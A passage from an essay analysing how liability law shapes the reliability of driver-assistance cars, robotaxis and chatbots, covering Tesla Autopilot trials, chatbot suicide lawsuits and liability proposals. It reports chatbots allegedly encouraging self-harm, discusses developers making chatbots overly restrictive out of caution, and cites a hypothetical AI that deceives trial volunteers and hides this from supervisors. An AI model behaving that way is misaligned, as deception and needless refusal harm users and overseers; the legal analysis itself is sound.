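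A rule could let volunteers accept risks to themselves while the developer remains liable to everyone else. In the agent's beta test, the businesses are the volunteers and their customers bear most of the harm. If the developer paid for all 5,000 failures, it would owe $5 million, and would run the test only if it expected to earn at least that much from the faster release. This liability is somewhat too strict, because human staff would have caused 1,500 of those failures anyway. But it would stop the developer from running the one-month test and leaving customers with the losses.

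## The record of lawsuits over driver assistance and driverless cars

Lawsuits over cars that steer themselves are the best test so far of the earlier predictions, because the injuries are often serious enough to take to trial. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes while a person remains responsible for watching the road. A driverless service, such as Waymo's taxis, has nobody at the wheel. A company that sells driver assistance can blame the driver, so it should expect a lower payment ratio than a driverless company.

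### Tesla's wins in 2023

Justine Hsu was using Autopilot on a city street near Los Angeles in 2019 when her Tesla Model S swerved into a curb. She alleged that the airbag broke her jaw and knocked out teeth, and she sought more than $3 million over the design of Autopilot and the airbag. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury awarded her nothing. Tesla had argued that it told owners in the manual not to use Autopilot on city streets. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned that the car could not drive itself, and they blamed Hsu's distraction.

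In the second case, Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 miles per hour in 2019, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his passengers, Lindsay Molander and her eight-year-old son, suffered severe injuries. They asked a Riverside County jury for $400 million plus punitive damages. Their lawyer showed jurors a Tesla safety analysis from 2017 that listed an "incorrect steering command" as a possible fault. Tesla answered that the analysis covered theoretical problems and that its engineers had dealt with this one. It also argued that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on.

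After four days the jury voted 9 to 3 that the car had no manufacturing defect. California requires at least nine votes for a civil verdict, so the jury would not have reached one if any of the nine had voted the other way.

The manual mattered more in Hsu's case than in Lee's, where the passengers struggled to prove that the software had caused the crash. They also lost on whether the car departed from its intended design, a question that suits software badly because every car with the same version runs the same code, as designed.

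### How the Key Largo crash happened

Tesla lost for the first time in August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the case whose warnings claim the previous section described. The driver, George McGee, was going home on an unlit two-lane road on the night of the crash. Autopilot had already locked him out 23 times for inattention. Its cruise control held the car to 45 miles per hour off the highway, so he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. The dashboard showed a notice that the cruise control would not brake.

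About a minute later he reached for his dropped phone, and the car hit the parked SUV. According to the pretrial order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it gave no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency brakes.

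McGee never denied his part. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and he accepted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed.

### The design the jury faulted

The plaintiffs argued that three changes to the car could have prevented the crash. Tesla could have used geofencing to keep Autopilot from running on roads it was not designed for. It could have watched the driver's eyes with a camera instead of checking for hands on the wheel. And it could have made the car brake for hazards outside its lane.

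Geofencing and camera monitoring are safeguards around the driving software, the kind of alternative predicted in the third section to be easiest to prove. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order changes, had recommended both kinds of safeguard to six carmakers after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. Tesla did not respond. The braking proposal was weaker because Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have worked in this crash.

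Tesla (2025), in its motion to overturn the verdict, argued that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It said tests of that year's most advanced models showed this, and that the plaintiffs' experts could not name a comparable car with all three features. This argument matters because Florida law requires juries to judge a design by the state of the art when the company made the product. But the law doesn't require an alternative design to be common. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking.

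Tesla's argument about causation was stronger. A Super Cruise car would have refused to steer itself on that road, but McGee would then have been driving by hand, with the same phone. Moore accepted that drivers run that stop sign without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, the other expert, admitted that it would be speculation to say McGee would have left his phone alone in an ordinary car. She argued more convincingly that if Tesla had suspended inattentive drivers like McGee for longer, he would probably not have had Autopilot that day. It is still unclear what he would have done without it, although a driver who has to steer can't look at the floor for long.

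Whether geofencing was worth its cost depends on numbers the trial did not settle. Suppose 500,000 owners would each pay $50 a year to keep using Autopilot on ordinary roads. Geofencing would then cost society $25 million a year in lost convenience. If each death is valued at $10 million, geofencing is worthwhile if it prevents more than 2.5 deaths a year. A carmaker that expected to pay for a third of the harm would add it only if it prevented more than 7.5. If Autopilot made ordinary roads safer overall, geofencing would not be worthwhile.

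Business groups attack the verdict for a different reason. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other associations point out that the plaintiffs claimed only that cars with driver assistance need these features, not that every car does. Tesla could therefore have reduced its legal risk by leaving driver assistance out, even if the technology saves lives on balance. They add that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake when nothing is there, and another car may then hit it from behind.

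As the fifth section explained, developers get no credit for the harm they prevent, which is a real problem for a feature that makes most drivers safer. This objection is weaker against geofencing, because Tesla could have limited Autopilot to highways, where the manual told people to use it.

### The award and the payment ratio

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled, and 33% to Tesla, and it valued the harm at about $129 million. Angulo's injuries accounted for $70 million. The other $59 million was for the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm. Tesla's 33% share came to $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

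Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. If the only possible outcomes at trial were winning outright and losing $243 million, refusing made financial sense only if Tesla thought its chance of losing was below about one in four. Tesla might well have thought so after winning Hsu and Lee, and it may also have valued a reputation for fighting lawsuits.

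The payment ratio here should compare what Tesla pays with the whole $129 million, even though the jury blamed McGee for most of it, because a design change that prevented the crash would have prevented all the harm. The ratio is 1.9, which is too high if Tesla pays this much after every such crash, but right if it pays this much after about 53% of them. The multiplier formula in the fourth section gives the same answer. The table shows how the ratio changes under the outcomes that Tesla and its supporters want.

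| Outcome | Tesla pays | Payment ratio | Ratio if Tesla pays after only half of such crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury's award | $243 million | 1.9 | 0.94 |
| Punitive damages of three times Tesla's share | $170 million | 1.3 | 0.66 |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $85 million | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| No punitive damages | $43 million | 0.33 | 0.17 |

These figures assume the jury valued the harm correctly, which Tesla disputes. The jury gave Angulo $16 million more than the plaintiffs had asked for. Tesla argued that comparable Florida cases supported no more than $15 million for him and $69 million in total. If the true harm were $69 million, the jury's award would be 3.5 times the harm. The range is wide because nobody can verify a dollar value for grief and pain.

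### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised nothing new, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

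Tesla's strongest argument is probably against the punitive damages. Florida allows them against a manufacturer only for recklessness "equivalent to manslaughter", and a state appeals court rejected them in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), another fatal Autopilot crash. The court reasoned that the system was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal courts normally follow state appeals courts on state law. Bloom nevertheless let the jury consider punitive damages. The defense law firm WSHB explains that she relied on Tesla's marketing together with its design choices and warnings. The firm thinks the marketing evidence also inflamed the jury.

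The second dispute is over how to calculate Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. The Chamber applies it to Tesla's $42.6 million share, which allows up to $127.7 million. It cites *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), in which the Florida Supreme Court compared a punitive award with the victim's compensation after the reduction for her own fault. Under Bloom's method, the Chamber says, a company with 1% of the fault for a $1 million loss could owe $3 million in punitive damages on a $10,000 share.

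*Coates* gives Tesla a serious legal argument. But Bloom's baseline makes more sense for deterrence, because a safer design prevents the same harm whether or not a jury also blames the driver.

Other groups filed briefs for Tesla on the same day in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company cannot deserve a $200 million punishment for an accident that was mainly the driver's fault. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or apply the lower cap. It also reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driving systems died in committee in March 2026, and that its sponsor can file it again.

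Tesla's handling of the crash data also affects how large the award should be. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla had said in August that an earlier ruling cleared it of bad faith. If a company can keep such data from victims, fewer of them will win, so the multiplier should be higher.

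### The cases that never reached a jury

Even if the three verdicts were a random sample of all Autopilot cases, one loss in three would be consistent with Tesla losing anywhere from about 1% to 91% of trials. They are not a random sample, because both sides choose which cases to settle. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* counted more than a dozen American deaths linked to Autopilot before Tesla faced its first significant finding of liability.

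Tesla has often settled shortly before trial. In April 2024 it did so with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died when his Model X hit a highway barrier in 2018. In June 2026 it settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2023 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). That crash involved Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which also requires a driver's attention.

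In September 2026 Tesla settled a case about a 2014 Model S that hit a parked fire truck in California, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The settlement spared Tesla a trial about Elon Musk's marketing claims, according to *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026). According to the Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026), the judge had already found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, and that ruling led to the settlement. The parties kept the terms secret.

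Without the settlement terms, nobody outside the company can calculate Tesla's payment ratio. Suppose three crashes each did $129 million of harm, one ended in a $243 million verdict against Tesla, as in *Benavides*, and Tesla settled the other two for $60 million each. It would pay $363 million for $387 million of harm, a ratio of 0.94. If the other two settled for $10 million each, the ratio would be 0.68, and it would fall further with every victim who never sued. Electrek puts the total of claims against Tesla over Autopilot and Full Self-Driving at up to $14.5 billion, but that is the amount plaintiffs have asked for, not the amount Tesla has paid.

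Secret settlements probably still deter, since the company knows what it paid. Their main drawback is that other carmakers, insurers and buyers don't learn which designs led to the payments.

Some pending claims look weaker than *Benavides*. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan 2026) describes a suit by the family of a 76-year-old woman killed when a Model 3 crashed into her home in Katy, Texas. The NTSB then found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, had also pressed the accelerator, but by less than 20%.

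Buyers who say they overpaid have had less success than crash victims. In October 2026 a federal appeals court undid a class action that accused Tesla of misleading customers about self-driving, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. Few buyers will sue if each has to do so alone over a few thousand dollars.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) argues that the verdict should warn Tesla that blaming the driver may no longer work with juries. That may be too strong, because the jury held the driver responsible for two thirds of the harm. Who the victims were may matter more. Hsu sued over a risk she had taken herself, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were strangers standing beside a parked SUV. Shavell's analysis suggests that liability does the most good when strangers get hurt.

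### Services with nobody to blame at the wheel

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, fell between driver assistance and driverless operation, because software drove the car but Uber employed a person to sit behind the wheel and take over if needed. The test car, a Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but had not identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

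Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, on secret terms. Blaming the operator would have done little to help Uber in a civil case, since employers are normally liable for their employees' carelessness on the job. Prosecutors declined to charge the company criminally, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had no operator in its taxis. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran into her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reportedly settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million. Although Cruise was only partly to blame, it apparently paid for most or all of her compensation, because it had money and the police could not find the human driver, who had fled. By contrast, a company that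 can shift blame to an owner pays less than its share.

The settlement was a small part of Cruise's losses from the accident. Three weeks after the accident, California suspended the company's driverless permits, saying it had misrepresented the safety of its cars and had not promptly shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise stopped all driverless operations, its chief executive resigned, and federal authorities later fined the company for filing incomplete reports. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024.

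Waymo has the best safety record and the most data. The study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, mentioned in the second section, compared third-party liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. In these claims, someone seeks payment from the party responsible for the driving.

| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) |
|---|---|---|
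| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 |
| Property damage | 9 | 78 |

With only two injury claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%, rather than 92%, because of chance alone. Claims also depend on legal responsibility, so when another driver hits a Waymo car from behind, there is usually no claim against Waymo. The crash rates from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which count crashes regardless of fault, show a smaller reduction of 68%.

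The theory predicts this record for a company that can't blame a driver, but ordinary damages are too small to explain it. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, put the average bodily injury claim in 2022 at about $26,500 and the average property damage claim at about $6,600. At those averages, the 24 injury claims and 69 property claims that Waymo avoided would have cost it about $1.1 million. Even if juries treated Waymo ten times as harshly as they treat ordinary drivers, it would have saved about $11 million. Waymo raised $5.6 billion from investors in 2024.

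Victims of ordinary drivers often settle for whatever the driver's insurance covers, so the average claim understates the harm, and a rich company may have to pay for all of that harm. Fear of one enormous verdict may therefore influence Waymo more than the average claim does. The example of Cruise, which lost its business over a single injury, may also influence Waymo more than the average claim does.

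Someone else may share the blame with the company even when a car has no driver. In 2025 the San Francisco cyclist Jenifer Hanki sued Waymo after a passenger opened a taxi door into her path. She alleged that Waymo's system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists had failed. A jury in such a case could divide the fault between the passenger and the company, much as the Florida jury did.

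### What made companies change their cars

Companies have changed their designs, names and monitoring after accidents, but they were usually under several kinds of pressure at the time. The table lists the main changes and the events that came before them.

| Change | Date | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Uber stopped its tests, then resumed with two people in each car | 2018 | Herzberg's death; Arizona withdrew its permission |
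| Tesla began checking drivers with a camera inside the car | 2021 | NTSB recommendations after fatal crashes |
| Cruise took its cars off the road and recalled their software | October–November 2023 | California suspended its permits |
| Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen alerts and suspend inattentive drivers | December 2023 | A federal investigation; Tesla had just won two trials |
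| Tesla replaced "beta" with "supervised" in the name of Full Self-Driving | 2024 | California's 2022 complaint about its advertising |
| Waymo changed how its cars respond to stopped school buses | December 2025 | Complaints from schools in Austin; a federal investigation |
| Tesla stopped selling Autopilot under that name in California | Early 2026 | The *Benavides* verdict; a California ruling that the name was deceptive |

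Regulatory action directly preceded most of these changes. The 2023 recall is the clearest case, because Tesla had just won in court twice and had little reason to fear juries. The pressure came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which had been investigating Autopilot and can force a recall. The recall did not include geofencing, and the agency later counted 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update.

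Lawsuits can't explain the change to Waymo's software, because its taxis had driven past school buses that were letting children on or off but had not hit anyone. A near miss gives nobody a claim, as the first section explained, but a regulator could act before a child got hurt.

Of these changes, only the end of the Autopilot name in 2026 could plausibly owe much to a verdict. But California had threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars in the state, the company's largest American market, if it kept misusing the name. Tesla also had a commercial reason to drop the name, because in January 2026 it stopped including automatic steering as standard on new cars in the United States and Canada, so buyers who wanted it had to subscribe to Full Self-Driving. This fits poorly with the Chamber's prediction that liability would drive companies to abandon driver assistance, since Tesla was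 directing customers toward a more ambitious system.

Regulators' fines may be no stronger a threat than lawsuits, though. The Chamber's brief gives the maximum federal penalty for a related series of safety violations as $105 million, about half of the punitive damages for one crash. Regulators had more influence through their power to order recalls and withdraw permits than through fines. Lawsuits may also help regulators by bringing out internal data, as the *Benavides* plaintiffs did, but neither the recall nor the California complaint depended on that case.

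Liability has also had no obvious effect on release dates. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, about three weeks before the *Benavides* trial began. Fortune (2025) reported that the test run had gone mostly well, with scattered problems such as a taxi driving in the opposing lane. Tesla writes the software for these taxis and runs the service, so there is no owner like McGee to share the blame. If the theory is right, Tesla will pay for a larger share of the harm its taxis cause than it has for harm involving Autopilot.

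## Lawsuits over chatbots and general-purpose models

When a family blames a chatbot for a death, the parties dispute whether the chatbot is a product and whether it caused the death. The developer can also argue that the chatbot's words are protected speech, or that federal law shields online services from such claims. In lawsuits over Tesla crashes, by contrast, nobody disputes that the car is a product or that the collision caused the injuries.

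| Case | Main allegation | Main defense | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot's design led a 14-year-old to suicide | The output is protected speech | Settled before trial |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide | He was already at risk, and ChatGPT urged him to seek help | Pending |
| Two Soelberg suits against OpenAI | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | OpenAI asked the federal court to defer to the state case | Federal suit allowed to proceed in April |
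| Florida State University shooting suit | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan | OpenAI could not have known and had no duty to warn | Dismissal contested in the fall |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public about safety | ChatGPT has strong protections for minors | Filed in October |

### Product or service

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, points out that product liability applies to products, but courts have usually treated software as a service. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service". According to National Law Review, this label will be decisive if a court accepts it.

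That is true only of the product claims. Families also sue for negligence, which covers services, and most design-defect law already resembles negligence. The product label matters more in California, where most of the cases against OpenAI are. Under *Barker*, once a plaintiff shows that a design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence case, she must prove that the developer was careless, using records the developer holds.

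Treating a chatbot as a service also brings risks for the developer. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over a person who had used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Nippon Life's complaint treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services and alleges that it practiced law without a license. Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania made a similar claim about medicine against Character Technologies in May.

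### The *Garcia* ruling

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented personalities. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the case (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). She treated the app as a product because Garcia's claims concerned design features, such as the lack of age checks. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but kept the product liability claims against all the defendants, according to Futurism.

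At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then allow a claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the chatbot was defective or caused the death. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026 without disclosing its terms, so no jury will decide either question.

### Protected speech

The US First Amendment limits liability for speech and protects people's right to receive it. Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. But she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that those words were speech, MTSU's First Amendment site reports.

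FIRE, a free-speech group, replies in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that courts have rejected similar suits against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that Conway was wrong. Their argument is strongest when a plaintiff objects to the ideas a chatbot expressed. It is weaker when she objects that the app never checked her child's age, since a company can add that check without censoring any idea. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and this case settled before any appeals court could review the ruling.

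The question is now before another Florida federal court, in the suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of content that someone else provides. If a user posts a lie on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. The dispute over chatbots is about who provides their answers. According to the law firm Houston Harbaugh, critics say the model writes the text, while developers can say that it summarizes existing information, much like a search engine.

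The critics have the better argument, because the statute treats anyone even partly responsible for creating content as its provider. The two defenses are also hard to combine, because the more firmly a developer claims the answers as its own speech, the harder it is to attribute them to somebody else.

Section 230 may not protect a platform even when users write the content. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively refused to let TikTok use it as a defense against the state's claims that the app's features are addictive, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

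### The user's own act

Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, unless the defendant could foresee it or caused the mental state behind it. This may be the developers' best defense.

Adam Raine, a California high school student, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself the following April, aged 16. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the wrongful-death suit his parents filed that August. They allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm.

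OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the lawsuit, summarized in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Neither point settles the case, because the law doesn't require a defect to be the only cause of a death, and a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one message and encourage despair in another.

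The number of suicides among chatbot users can't settle whether chatbots caused them. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so at that rate roughly 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. Chat transcripts are better evidence, and families usually have them or can demand them from the company.

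The misuse defense is weaker when the victim never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and Soelberg's sued in federal court. Both suits claim that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI might tell a jury that Soelberg misused ChatGPT, but it can't make that argument about Adams. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue alongside the state one, without deciding whether either had merit.

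In the Florida shooting case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept this defense only from companies that know little about their users' plans, developers will have a reason to monitor conversations less.

Some newer suits are more like ordinary product-failure cases, because the user allegedly followed the chatbot's advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's health advice made him delay care until he had a massive blood clot in the lungs.

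These defenses lower the payment ratio even for valid claims. Suppose a family with a valid claim has a 90% chance of getting past Section 230, an 80% chance of getting past the speech defense and a 50% chance of proving causation. If these chances are independent, the family would win 36% of the time. On the running example's cost curve, a strictly liable developer that expected to pay for 36% of the harm it caused would let failures happen about 1.7 times as often as is socially best. If courts permanently rejected the speech and Section 230 defenses, that figure would drop to about 1.4.

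### The pending cases

By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Character Technologies faced at least ten known suits, and seven of the people the suits concerned had died by suicide, according to the psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026). By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco was handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI alone (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, The San Francisco Focal, 2026). A central question in those suits was still whether ChatGPT is a product.

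Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14 with separate but largely identical suits. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also object to the company's collection of children's data, and Iowa added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

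These are consumer protection suits rather than tort suits. A state that sues over deceptive claims doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so it can act on harms too small or too uncertain for a family's lawsuit. But the penalties don't have to match the harm, and a company can reduce its legal risk by making fewer safety claims instead of making its product safer.

Settlements can be large. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had just agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its social networks. However, 42 attorneys general were behind that litigation in 2023, compared with the eight states suing OpenAI.

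### What the companies changed

| Change | Date | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI showed a suicide hotline notice when users wrote about self-harm | October 2024 | *Garcia*, filed the same week |
| Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers | December 2024 | A second suit, by Texas families |
| ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions | Early August 2025 | Press reports about users' delusions |
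| OpenAI published plans for better crisis responses | August 26, 2025 | *Raine*, filed the same day |
| OpenAI added parental controls | September 2025 | *Raine*; a federal inquiry; a Senate hearing |
| Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 | November 2025 | Several suits; the federal inquiry; a Senate bill |
| OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behavior | January 2026 | Seven more suits in November |
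| OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls | August 2026 | Florida's suit in June |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed to these changes, particularly in October 2024, when regulators had barely begun to look at chatbots. But no court had yet awarded damages when the companies made the changes, so they were responding at most to expected costs. OpenAI could not have written its August 2025 plans in response to a suit filed the same day, although the suit may have affected when it published them.

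Lawsuits also generated much of the publicity, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Meta offers a rough comparison. In late August 2025 it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide with teenagers. The pressure came from a Reuters report on its internal chatbot rules and a senator's investigation, not a bereaved family's suit. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Publicity and regulators can therefore produce similar changes without a lawsuit, but the suits probably made some changes happen sooner.

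The changes were also mostly safeguards around the model, which should be the easiest alternatives to prove in court, as discussed in the third section. OpenAI did work on the model itself, and in October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77%.

### What counts as a failure

A conversation can go wrong without any single message being clearly wrong, unlike a refund, which is either correct or not. The father of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into dark philosophical discussions over three months. An explanation of Stoicism, for example, is harmless to most people who ask for one. The father also alleges that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone after his son wrote about suicide, which would be a much clearer failure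 if true.

A chatbot's measured reliability depends on whether it is calculated per message or per person. Suppose a chatbot responds well to 99% of messages about suicide, and one person sends 300 of them. If errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that it responds badly at least once. At 99.9% reliability, the chance is still 26%. Real errors are probably not independent, since OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. A developer that measures only single messages will miss this. It would be better to measure reliability across all of a person's conversations, with extra weight on people at high risk.

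A small failure rate can affect many people when a chatbot is widely used. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. If its chatbot responded badly to 9% of them, that would be 108,000 people a week. The true number is probably much lower, because the 9% comes from a 91% score on deliberately difficult tests.

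### Refusing too much

A developer can avoid most of these suits by having its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide, medicine or grief. If such conversations prevented five deaths for every two they contributed to, the developer would risk liability for the two and get no credit for the five. It would therefore have reason to end the conversations, even though more people would die as a result. Some plaintiffs want this kind of cutoff. The Habib suit faults ChatGPT for continuing to talk, but ending a conversation can also leave a person in crisis alone.

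Some evidence suggests that developers have overcorrected. In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raine suit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said this had made it less useful to many users without mental health problems, and promised to relax the limits. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors went further, because it removed the service from teenagers who benefited as well as those who were harmed. Neither company has published figures showing whether the lost benefits outweighed the prevented harm.

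Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, written after the *Garcia* ruling, that plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Nothing like that has happened so far. OpenAI kept releasing new models as the number of suits grew, and Altman's promise shows that the company is also under commercial pressure to refuse fewer requests.

Lawsuits can also lead to narrow restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked after his ex-girlfriend, who considered him dangerous, said he had used ChatGPT to harass her. The order did not restrict other users.

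## Judging proposals for AI-specific liability

A new liability rule affects reliability by changing what developers expect to pay. We can therefore ask whether each proposal raises or lowers the payment ratio, for whose harm, how it affects the care that deployers and users take, and how far a court's mistakes could move the ratio from 1.

The alternative to any new rule is existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Legal experts told her that existing law may be too weak and that few precedents show who pays when an AI agent does harm. As the fourth section showed, existing law may give the running example's developer a payment ratio of only 0.1, which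 costs society $34.8 million a year. A proposal can therefore cost society well over the $20 million minimum and still be better than existing law.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable and add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe, because the courts might not be working after the catastrophe itself. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining and doesn't tell its supervisors. Some of the volunteers suffer terrible side effects and sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and next time the harm could be far greater.

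The company in the fourth section is worth $100 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, $900 billion of which it could never pay. If there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster, or about one a year, and each does $2 million of harm, a court following Weil would add $900 million in punitive damages each time. The company would then expect to pay about $1 billion a year instead of $100 million, raising its payment ratio from 0.1 to 1. It would buy the $80 million safeguard it rejected under ordinary strict liability, provided the safeguard halved the near misses as well as the risk of disaster.

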